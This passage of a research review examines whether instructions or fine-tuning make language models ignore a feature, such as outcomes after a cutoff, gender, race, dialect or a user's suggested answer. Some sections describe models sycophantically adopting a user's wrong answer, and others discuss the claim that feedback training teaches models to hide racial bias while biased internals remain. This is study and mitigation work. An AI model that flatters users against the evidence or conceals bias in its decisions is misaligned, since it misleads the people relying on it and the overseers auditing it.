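That information may not have been the outcome itself. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five models only on questions whose outcomes became known after the models' cutoffs. Four still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 on a scale based on Brier scores. They couldn't have memorized the answers, but their background knowledge was fresher for events soon after the cutoff. Some of Li and colleagues' gap may have the same cause. A model that used background from 2024 would still break an instruction to use nothing after January 2023, but that is a different failure from recalling the outcome.

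A sudden jump at the cutoff is better evidence of remembered outcomes, because background knowledge should go out of date gradually. Zhang and Stadie looked for such jumps in four newer models and at first found no significant ones, though they could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. They then found a jump of 0.078 for one model, GPT-5.5, by comparing against forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known.

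### The same figures under another date

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) uses a counterfactual pair, two prompts that differ only in the date they state, instead of comparing different questions. Both prompts supply the current interest rate, inflation and growth, and tell the model to use no other knowledge from after a cutoff, such as 15 May 2002. One prompt says that today is 15 May 2005, the true date of the figures, and the other says that it is 15 February 2030. The model then forecasts one of the three figures for a year later. If it uses only the supplied figures and knowledge from up to the cutoff, its forecast should be the same under both dates.

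The researchers collected 100 forecasts for each prompt, using figures from 80 quarters between 2005 and 2025. Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed the test for all three statistics. The differences were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the pandemic of 2020. With figures from November 2008, forecasts were lower under the true date because the models usually interpreted the figures as the start of a recession. Under the 2030 date, they put more emphasis on inflation. With figures from May 2021, growth forecasts were higher under the true date because the models identified a recovery from the pandemic.

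These two cases show that the instruction failed, but not that the models remembered the following year's figures. A real forecaster in November 2008 would have known about the crisis, and the models were supposed to ignore it only because the pretended cutoff was three years earlier. In a second version of the test, the cutoff matched the true date, and the models failed again. This time, some of them did use knowledge of later events. For example, Qwen3's explanation for a forecast dated August 2008 referred to the collapse in oil prices at the end of that year.

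Eliseev and Seleznev also checked whether the models were simply reacting to an unusual year such as 2030. They moved the pretended cutoff to August 2025, which left little to ignore, and tried dates up to 2035. The forecasts still varied somewhat, and Qwen3's depended on the season, but this variation was mostly much smaller than the difference between forecasts made with the true and false dates. They treat a failed test as a serious warning, but not as proof, that a model used later information.

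Models don't often cite later events openly. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split three models' written reasons into single claims and estimated how much each claim affected the forecast. When the models were given only a date instruction, claims containing information from after the pretended cutoff accounted for 1.0% to 5.2% of the total effect. For questions whose outcomes no model could have known, the figure was 0.2% to 0.6%. This method misses any influence that the model doesn't write down.

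### Facts without a date

Even a model that follows the instruction as well as it can must know when each fact became public. A study by Federal Reserve staff and a co-author, *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), suggests that this is difficult. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first published figure for economic growth in a given quarter and told it not to use data for any later quarter. They then calculated two quantities:

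error = published growth − the model's estimate

surprise = growth in the next quarter − what professional forecasters had expected

If the forecasters used the available information well, nobody could have predicted the surprise. A model that ignored later quarters should therefore make errors unrelated to the surprise.

Crane and colleagues found no relationship in a simple comparison, but one appeared when they controlled for the forecasters' expectations and for growth in the same quarter and the two before it. A surprise of one percentage point was associated with an estimate for the previous quarter that was 0.16 points higher in 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, and 0.27 points higher in 1960 to 1989. Over the whole period, including 2020, there was no significant relationship. They call this evidence preliminary. They do not report the same test without the instruction, so the result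 doesn't show whether the instruction helped.

Their test of publication dates is easier to interpret. They asked the model to imagine that it was 5 p.m. on a particular day in 2014 or early 2015 and to name the latest available figures for 13 economic statistics. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers about at least one statistic named figures that had not yet been published. It also often named old figures when newer ones were available. Much of the text a model learns from is undated, so the model may be unable to tell which facts the instruction covers.

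### When the instruction seems to work

Such instructions have worked better in other experiments. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier cutoff date, and counted how often their answers changed to fit it. The instruction worked for 82.5% of questions that asked directly about a later fact, such as who was president, but for only 19.2% of questions whose answers a later event affected indirectly. For example, a model given a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them until 2021.

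Reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions. With one wording of the instruction, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48%, compared with 15% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14% for GPT-4o. The tasks differ from those of Li and colleagues, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A model can infer that people in 2018 expected the Olympics in 2020 and choose that answer even though its training data shows otherwise. A question about a war or an election may have no such obvious answer, and the model has to produce the probability it would have given if it hadn't been trained on the outcome.

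The wording of the prompt matters too. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their years before answering. On questions about 900 historical events, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. On indirect questions like the one about the Olympics, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 50.5% to 66.4% with this method, but fell to 25.1% when it was just asked to think step by step.

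The 900 questions asked whether an event of a given name had ever occurred, and the right answer was "no" if the event came after the pretended cutoff. A model can get this right by recalling the event's year and comparing it with the cutoff, which uses the fact it is supposed to ignore. That is good enough for playing a historical character, but it doesn't show that a forecast is free of the fact's influence.

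### A model that never learned the outcome

The most direct solution is to train a model on old text only. Kelly (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, describes models with up to 4 billion parameters, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, trained on text up to that year. They perform almost as well as ordinary models of similar size on general tests, though they lag on several tasks. *DatedGPT* (2026) uses models of this kind to measure how much later text improves predictions of past events, and finds that it gives most of the models tested a significant advantage. But such models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so their forecasts cannot replace a large model's blinded decisions.

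To isolate the effect of seeing an outcome, Zhang and Stadie further trained two copies of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens, including invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's articles stated what had happened, while the other's had the outcomes removed, so both copies gained similar background knowledge. A single article with the outcome improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 compared with the second, and 64 articles improved it by 0.063. On questions for which neither copy saw an article, their scores did not differ.

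Zhang and Stadie also calculate how much a partial memory is worth. Let *h* be the model's honest forecast, *y* the outcome and *w* the strength of the memory, from 0 to 1. If the model states

*p* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*

its squared error falls from (*h* − *y*)² to (1 − *w*)²(*h* − *y*)². Suppose the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens. The error is 0.36. A memory of strength 0.5 moves the forecast to 70% and cuts the error to 0.09, which is already three-quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer outright. So an ignore instruction that halved the pull of a perfect memory would still leave three-quarters of the unfair advantage.

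The experiment with the two copies measured the effect of knowing the outcomes, not of an instruction to ignore them. To test such an instruction with the same design, a researcher could tell the copy that had seen the outcomes to ignore them, then measure how much its forecasts still differed from those of the copy that never saw them.

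## What an ignore instruction does inside the model

Telling a model to ignore a feature has closed some gaps between groups, left others open and reversed a few. The way a model moves information between tokens may partly explain these mixed results.

### Drawing less or pushing back

Each layer of a model contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network. At the last token, where the model computes its answer, each attention head gives every token in the prompt a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the head brings in information from the tokens in those proportions. The feed-forward network then processes the result without any further information from other tokens. The heads and the network add their outputs to the token's existing list of numbers, so the final list is the token's starting list plus the outputs of every attention and feed-forward step (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues,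 2026, *How Language Models Process Negation*). If one treats the last rescaling step as fixed, the log-odds of "yes" are also a sum, and each component pushes them up or down.

The word "woman" is still in the prompt, so an ignore instruction can only make the attention heads draw less information from it or add an influence that counteracts its effect.

Here is an invented illustration of the second possibility:

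score = merit + *b* × *f* − *c* × *f*

The feature *f* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. In this formula, *b* is the feature's pull on the score (not the blinded decision, as in earlier formulas), and *c* is the correction that the instruction adds. A woman therefore scores *b* − *c* higher than a man with the same merit. Gender's influence disappears only if *c* equals *b* in every context in which people use the model. The table compares a fixed correction of 0.4 with an instruction that halves the pull instead:

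| Context | Gap without instruction | Gap with a correction of 0.4 | Gap with half the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Job offer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Flat | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.47** | **0.07** | **0.23** |

The fixed correction looks much better on average, but it leaves more than half of the gap in job offers. For the flat, it turns a gap in women's favour into one against them that is three times as large. Halving the pull always leaves part of the gap but never reverses it.

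A fixed correction would explain why, in Christian and Mazor's test, GPT-4.1 switched from favouring men to favouring women for a scholarship. If company details increase *b*, it would also explain why gaps can be large when an employer adds them. One correction is unlikely to suit every context, because Nguyen and Tan found that even a seemingly harmless change to the prompt template could change how a model represents race.

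None of this proves that models work this way, because we can choose a value of *c* to fit any pair of results from before and after an instruction. The instruction might also raise everyone's score or introduce a new preference. We can only tell which of these happens by examining the activations.

### Negation and banned words

Researchers looking inside models have mostly studied the effects of simpler requests, such as a question containing "not" or a ban on a word. In the study closest to the illustration, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the second in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Models repeated their original answer more often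 when they were more confident in it.

In Gemma 3 12B, adding "not" changed the last token's activations in much the same direction whatever the question was. The average similarity to the typical change reached 0.85, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Subtracting this typical change restored the model's original answer in up to 49% of cases.

Later layers responded to this change by drawing less from the original answer's source and pushing towards another answer. One attention head reduced its weight on words such as "Spain" from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Parts of the feed-forward networks promoted a default alternative, such as "Paris", largely regardless of which answer the model had to avoid. This push worked against the instruction when the default was itself the answer to avoid. In failed cases, the push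 was present but too weak, and doubling the effect of "not" on these parts made the model change 41% of its answers.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar shortfall with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Across six models, adding "not" shifted the log-odds toward the right answer at least 95% of the time, but the right answer ended up more likely than the wrong one in only 45% to 58% of cases. Some attention heads in later layers promoted the wrong answer. When the researchers blocked attention from bringing in information from most of the prompt, starting at the best layer for each model, accuracy rose to between 64% and 69%.

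An explicit ban on a word also works less well when the word is the natural answer. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. The model broke the ban in 5% of its answers when the word's probability without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%.

Among these high-probability words, the ban lowered the probability by 0.90 on average where it worked, but by only 0.19 where it failed. A fixed correction could still produce this gap, because the same push in log-odds can have very different effects on probabilities. A push of −4 reduces a probability of 95% to about 26%, but 99.9% only to about 95%. However, Rana also found that the ban made the word more likely in about 16% of all prompts, which a fixed correction cannot explain. Naming a word to ban it can apparently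 promote it, and the words "ignore gender" might likewise draw attention to gender.

Rana also used activation patching to find where the ban takes effect. Inserting the last token's activations from a prompt without the ban made almost no difference in the first 18 of the model's 28 layers. In the final layers, it raised the banned word's probability by up to 0.38 when the ban had worked, so the ban took effect in those layers. The attention weights on the banned word were nearly the same whether the model obeyed or not, so an auditor could not have used them to predict whether the ban would work.

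### "Do not think of a white bear"

Several of these studies borrow an idea from psychology. In 1987, Daniel Wegner and colleagues published a study of people who tried not to think of a white bear, and later research examined when such attempts backfire. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the usual explanation, which is that people have to bring a thought to mind to check whether they are avoiding it. The attempt is more likely to backfire when they are also busy with something else.

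To look for a similar effect in language models, Mann and colleagues built ReboundBench, a set of 5,000 prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep." To roughly imitate being busy, they added up to 1,024 tokens of other text after the ban. They tested nine models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. In most of them, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the ban than after the longest added texts, and the effect was strongest when the added text was about the same topic. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such rebound. Mann and colleagues suspect this may be because it was trained on more synthetic text, but they did not test that explanation.

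This comparison cannot support the word "rebound", which suggests that the ban backfired. Showing that would require a case with no ban, and the comparison only covers a recent ban and a distant one. The banned word may be more likely simply because it appeared a moment ago.

A second experiment gives better evidence of what happens inside a model. Mann and colleagues switched off the more than 1,000 attention heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct one at a time. Switching off most of them had almost no effect on the forbidden word, but a few changed its logit by up to 4, enough to multiply or divide its odds by about 55. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total rebound effect. The strongest suppressors were mostly in layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifiers in layers 12 to 17. In this model, the word's final probability depended on the balance between heads that suppressed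 it and heads that amplified it, much like *b* and *c* in the illustration.

Another way to study a ban is to test whether the forbidden concept can still be read from the model's activations. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained probes for 17 concepts and applied them to prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment." One version added nothing, one asked the model to include a white bear, and one told it not to mention white bears. A fourth version banned "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" instead, to check that the probe was not just responding to the words "white bear".

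The table shows the average probe scores for the versions without a named ban. A score of 1 means that the probe was certain it had found the concept:

| Model | Concept absent | Banned by description | Requested by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

In all three models, the banned concept was much easier to read than an absent one, but harder than a requested one. The strongest version of the white bear effect would have made the banned concept the easiest to read. The difference between banned and absent concepts was smaller in the middle layers than in the early and late ones.

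The scores in the table come from activations averaged over all tokens, including those of the ban itself. A probe may therefore have recognized the description of the bear, which would show only that the model had processed the instruction. The last token's activations are more relevant to what the model does next. At that token in Llama, a ban that named the concept had its largest effect in layer 3, with a score of 0.67 compared with 0.39 when the concept was absent. The effect faded in deeper layers, where a probe could still detect a requested concept.

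Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that the banned concept influenced the models' writing. On their measure of similarity in meaning, texts written under a ban scored 0.285, slightly above the 0.273 for texts written without one. But texts written under a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, scored even higher, at 0.297. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers left out texts that broke the ban on the concept itself. Still, the small increase may be a general effect of banning anything.

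In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic told nine Claude models to copy out a sentence and, while copying, either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". They represented each word by a direction in the activations and measured how closely the activations matched it only while the models were writing the sentence. This avoids counting the words of the instruction.

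Every model's activations matched the word's direction more closely under "think about" than under "don't think about". Even under "don't think about", most models' activations matched that direction more closely than the directions of unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. A remark such as "I don't often think about aquariums" made little or no difference compared with its positive version, so the models were responding to more than the word "don't".

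In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, a word that the model was told to think about was strongly represented in the middle layers but returned to its normal level by the final layer. In the Claude 3 models, it was still above normal at the final layer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets this as the difference between representing a word silently and being about to write it.

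The instruction "do not think about" does not leave a trace of the concept in every model. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, repeated the copying task with 25 open models and compared the results with prompts without an instruction. Most models reduced the concept to about the level seen without an instruction, although some kept a weak trace. Copying an unrelated sentence gives a model no reason to use the concept, whereas a description of the Arctic, as in Ramnauth and Scassellati's test, makes a polar bear hard to avoid. A loan application may be more like the Arctic test than the copying task if the model associates gender with creditworthiness.

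### From words to decisions

These studies concern whether a model says or thinks about a word, rather than how it makes a decision. A model can comply with a ban on "Paris" by choosing another word. In a loan decision, the model can answer only "yes" or "no", and the applicant's gender can make one answer more likely even if the model never mentions it.

A concept can also be readable inside a model without the model using it, as the experiments with BERT showed. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), changes to selected parts of a model reduced gender and race bias by 6% to 34%, but the model could still recognize the groups that names suggest. Even if the final layer holds little information about gender after an ignore instruction, gender may still have affected the decision, because an earlier layer could have used it to make "yes" more likely.

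No published study appears to have traced how an instruction such as "ignore gender" affects a model's internal processing when it makes a decision about a person. The nearest equivalent is a study of factual questions, *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024). Minder, Du and colleagues gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and asked for the capital. The correct answer was Paris if the model was told to ignore the context and London if it was told to rely on it. After further training on this task, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly under both instructions for about 90% of the questions or more.

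The researchers then located the instruction's effect by activation patching:

1. They ran the same question with "ignore the context" and with "only listen to the context".
2. They took what the attention heads had added to the last token in layers 12 to 16 of one run and inserted it into the other. This was enough to switch the answer from London to Paris or back.
3. They checked when the answer itself appeared. London had a low probability until after layer 24, so the earlier layers had probably recorded which source to use, and later layers then retrieved the answer from it.
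4. They searched layer 16 for a single direction that carried this choice.

Setting the value along that direction to −6 or 6 could make the model ignore or follow the context with no instruction in the prompt. The model then got both answers right 83% of the time, compared with 95% when it received the instructions. The same direction also worked in the version of Llama without the extra training, which got both answers right 73% of the time.

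Here the instruction acts more like a switch than a correction, because it selects between two complete answers, one in the prompt and one in the model's memory. If the switch works, the false statement has no influence, however persuasive it is. A loan applicant's file doesn't give the model two answers to choose between. Gender and income come from the same text and contribute to the same score, and the model has no stored answer for that applicant without the gender. Minder and colleagues' arithmetic problems are a little closer to the loan case, since the context changed one number or step in a calculation. Llama did much worse on these, which may be partly because it had not trained on arithmetic.

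How a feature affects an answer is easier to trace when the prompt contains no ignore instruction. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, tested three models on science questions that they answered correctly until the user endorsed a wrong answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion began to affect the last token around layer 12, but the answer was settled only after layer 16. Switching off a small set of attention heads in the earlier layers removed most of the agreement with the user and hardly reduced accuracy on the same questions when the user gave no opinion. In Mistral and Gemma, more heads carried the opinion.

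Adding "ignore my opinion" to these prompts would directly test the illustration. If the early heads then brought in less of the opinion, the instruction would be reducing *b*. If they brought in just as much and later layers cancelled it, the instruction would be adding *c*. In that case, varying the strength of the opinion would show whether *c* changes as much as *b* does.

But one instruction may have to deal with several paths. The same early heads carried the opinion when users described their preferred answer without naming it. When users just asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer, so an instruction that only blocked the effect of the early heads could fail to prevent this.

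## Training a model to disregard a feature

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples. It changes the model's weights, which an ignore instruction does not, and so affects how the model responds to every later prompt. In each training step, a program compares the model's output with a target, calculates a loss (a number that grows with the mismatch) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

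In the earlier illustration, a loss that depends only on the answers is just as low when gender's pull *b* and the correction *c* both equal 0.4 as when both equal zero. The model has stopped using gender only if both are zero. If both are 0.4, the gap can reopen in other contexts, because the loss covers only the training examples.

### Giving both versions the same answer

The simplest method, counterfactual data augmentation, edits the training data. For loans, it works like this:

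1. Take a past application and its decision, such as a man's application that a loan officer approved.
2. Copy it and swap the words that state the gender.
3. Give the copy the same decision.
4. Train the model on both.

If *y* is the decision, the loss for the pair is

−ln P(*y* | man) − ln P(*y* | woman)

*FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a software package for such methods, calls this the two-sided version. A one-sided version discards the originals. If men received more approvals in the original data, the one-sided version would reverse that pattern. Keeping the originals as well makes gender useless for predicting the decision.

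The method doesn't remove the influence of proxies for the feature. If loan officers tended to reject people with career breaks, the copies preserve that tendency and the model can learn it. The method also copies bad decisions, so when an officer rejected a woman because of her gender, the model learns from the new example to reject a man with the same file.

### Training towards the blinded decision

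Consistency training uses the model's own replies as targets, so it needs no past decisions. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used it to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to disregard a user's suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. They saved the model's reasoning and answer to the question alone, then added a suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B", and trained the model to give the saved reply anyway. They picked the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes correct and the model could not succeed by always rejecting it.

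The saved reply is a blinded decision, so this training directly targets the distance from it. If the reply consists of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss is

output loss = −Σₜ ln P(*y*ₜ | prompt with the suggestion, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this with a version that matches activations. Let *h*(*l*, *t*) be the model's activations at layer *l* and token *t* when the prompt contains the suggestion, and *h*₀(*l*, *t*) those of the original model without it. Then

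activation loss = average over *l* and *t* of ‖*h*(*l*, *t*) − *h*₀(*l*, *t*)‖²

The average covers only the shared text at the end of both prompts, so it leaves out the suggestion itself. In principle, this loss is harder to lower by hiding the suggestion's influence. A model that carried the suggestion through its middle layers and cancelled it at the end would have a low output loss but a high activation loss.

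Before any training, Irpan and colleagues used activation patching to test whether Gemma 2 2B would avoid a user's wrong suggestion more often if its activations matched those from the same prompt without the suggestion. The model avoided the suggestion 49% of the time without patching, 86% when they replaced the activations at every layer, and 65% when they replaced only those at layer 20.

They then trained five models. The table shows how often each avoided the wrong suggestion:

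| Model | Before training | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on questions without a suggestion changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. The training reduced the suggestion's influence on all the Gemma models but did not eliminate it. After training, Gemma 3 27B still chose the suggested wrong option in 20% of cases. Most of these choices probably reflect the suggestion, because the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly without one and so would seldom have chosen that particular wrong option by itself.

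The two losses also changed Gemma 3 4B differently. The loss that matches outputs made the answers to the two prompts more alike but pushed the prompts' activations further apart. A model can therefore learn to give the blinded answer without processing the prompt as if the suggestion were absent.

### Transfer to other features

A developer can't train against every feature that might influence a model, so it matters whether training against one also reduces the influence of others. Chua and colleagues trained a model to disregard only suggested answers, then tested it on eight other influences. They also trained a control model on its own replies to ordinary questions without suggestions. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when something in the prompt favoured it. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order tests, it shows how often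 the model changed its answer.

| Influence | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Black square beside an option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| **Average of all eight untrained influences** | **43** | **38** | **27** |

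The control model also improved, so some of the benefit came from further training of any kind, but consistency training still did clearly better on most influences. Varying the wording of the suggestion helped too. Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases, and with only one wording, the reduction for influences the model wasn't trained on fell from 37% to 20%. Consistency training barely changed the effect of option order, perhaps because the order adds no text that the model could learn to skip.

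*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, October 2026) made a stricter comparison, training Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods on the same 1,213 questions. The methods were output matching, activation matching, attention-pattern matching and a newer one, rate matching, which rewards the model for choosing the suggested option about as often with the suggestion as without it. According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), rate matching leaves the model free to mention the suggestion in its reply.

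All four methods made the models follow suggestions less, but the effect depended heavily on where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. In training, the suggestion always came before the question. When it also came before the question in the test, every method removed at least 80% of its influence. When it came after the answer options, matching activations or attention removed only 14% to 28%. When it came at the end of the prompt, output matching made Llama follow wrong suggestions more than it had before training. The effect of rate matching on Llama depended least on position.

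Transfer was also weaker than Chua and colleagues had found. Output matching barely changed how Llama responded to five other kinds of influence. This might be because Gupta and colleagues used fewer examples, a single position for the suggestion, and direct answers without reasoning. When they varied the position during training, the effect extended to suggestions at the end of the prompt, but in Llama it halved for suggestions at the beginning.

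Rate matching appeared to transfer best, but in Gemma this was partly because the trained model favoured answer D. It answered D to 54% of questions that contained no suggestion, which would make it seem to resist suggestions of A, B and C.

Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones on questions that the models got wrong by themselves. Gupta and colleagues count this as a failure because users are sometimes right. But the training should achieve this result if the standard is the blinded decision, since a model that disregards the user's opinion must also disregard correct ones. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the opinion contains useful evidence.

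### Where the training acts

Gupta and colleagues also examined a small set of attention heads that carry suggestions to the answer even before fine-tuning. Most of the errors that remained after training still depended on these heads. Replacing the heads' activations with those from a prompt without the suggestion corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while doing the same for random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Most of these errors involved influences the models had not been trained on, so the result is better evidence of weak transfer than of how the models handle the suggestions they were trained on.

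In a second experiment, the researchers copied attention weights from the trained models into the original ones, one block of layers at a time. For activation matching and attention matching, copying either of the two blocks before the critical heads reproduced about half to three-quarters of the improvement, while copying the layers after those heads reproduced at most 8%. So these methods mostly seem to reduce how much of the suggestion gets through, which corresponds to lowering *b*, and do little to cancel it later. For Llama after output matching, however, the later layers reproduced about a quarter of the improvement.

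### Race and gender in longer answers

Suggested answers are convenient to study because deleting a sentence gives the blinded prompt. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead studied race and gender, using open-ended requests such as health advice. They started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts without references to people. This model treated racial and gender groups similarly but wasn't very helpful.

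They then used reinforcement learning, which makes replies more likely if they score well with a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences. Without any countermeasure, the replies improved, but the gaps between groups grew on the yes-or-no questions from Tamkin and colleagues.

The reward model contributed to this. When Demir and colleagues gave it the same reply under two versions of a prompt, it scored the reply higher under the "white" version in 69% of comparisons and under the "male" version in 74%. A constant bonus for one group would do no harm, because training compares only replies to the same prompt. But the white label raised the scores of replies written for the white version by 0.33 on average, and those of replies written for the Black version by only 0.15. The reward model therefore also favoured replies tailored to the stated group, and the trained model learned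 to tailor them.

One countermeasure penalized differences in next-token probabilities between the two versions of the prompt. The resulting model did well on yes-or-no tests, but in longer answers it inserted short demographic phrases, after which the two replies diverged. A better method took the replies to one version, swapped the demographic words, and used the reward model to score them under the other version. It then penalized any difference between their average score and that of the replies written for that other version. Because both sets of replies were scored under the same prompt, the reward model's reaction to the prompt itself cancelled out.

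Every countermeasure slowed the growth of bias, but none brought it back to its original level. Three language models scored the longer answers, grading each reply without seeing its counterpart, so they may have missed subtle differences. Still, the result for the next-token penalty shows that a model can pass a yes-or-no test and yet treat groups differently when it writes a paragraph.

### What general safety training leaves behind

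Developers train most commercial models more broadly, by rewarding replies that people rate as helpful and harmless. This has made openly prejudiced answers rare. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 was given ambiguous questions designed to elicit stereotypes, and 98% of the time it correctly replied that it had too little information.

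Bai and colleagues then gave eight models an indirect test. The model receives two names or groups, such as Julia and Ben, and has to assign each word in a list to one of them. The bias score is

share of Julia's words that concern weddings + share of Ben's words that concern the office − 1

A score of 1 means every word followed the stereotype, and 0 means no association. The average scores across the models showed significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black".

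A model that assigns words to groups isn't deciding anything about a person, so this kind of test may not predict its decisions. To check, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write short profiles of two people and decide, for instance, which should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. The odds of a stereotypical decision were about 2.7 times as high for each 1-point increase in the association score.

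This evidence is weaker than it sounds. GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word list could have influenced the decision that followed, and the decisions closely matched the words. A forced choice between two similar people, as in Chen and Xiao's résumé test, also gives the model little besides their group on which to base a decision. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time. Bai and colleagues recommend the association test only as a first indicator of where to look. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024) argues more generally that the size of such effects depends on which prompts researchers choose, and that prompts producing a large effect are not too hard to find.

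### Dialect as a proxy for race

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. It used prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be", which never mentioned race, and compared the probabilities of adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy". In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard American English. They sentenced 27.7% of murderers who spoke African American English to death, compared with 22.8% of those who spoke standard American English.

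To see what human feedback changes, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which had. The table shows how favourable the five most strongly associated adjectives were, from −2 to 2:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans by name | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judging speakers from their dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

They conclude that human feedback teaches models to hide their racism. What the models say about a named group improves greatly, while the change for dialect is not significant. But the comparison involves only one pair of models, which may differ in other ways, and too few measurements to rule out a moderate improvement for dialect. The figures also don't show that the models are hiding anything, because the training may have covered questions about race but not dialect, and so left their response to dialect unchanged.

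Later work suggests that the problem persists in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on 35 pairs of texts that differ only in dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grows when a model compares two speakers directly, much as Bai and colleagues found for other stereotypes. The contrast between dialect and named groups is less consistent, since every model tested in *Aligning to What?* (2025) also had unfavourable associations with African Americans as a named group.

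Feedback might not help with dialect, partly because reward models also generally favour replies in mainstream English, even when the user writes in African American English (*Rejected Dialects*, 2025).

Real decisions usually involve more evidence than a tweet, and concrete evidence may weaken the effect of dialect, just as school records weakened the effect of demographic labels. The percentages from the invented trials are therefore a poor estimate of what would happen with a full case file.

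### Telling removal from concealment

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, looked for a hidden effect of race in a model whose decisions were already nearly equal. They gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. It approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with white names, and only 22 pairs received different decisions. But inside the model, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer until the last, where it nearly disappeared.

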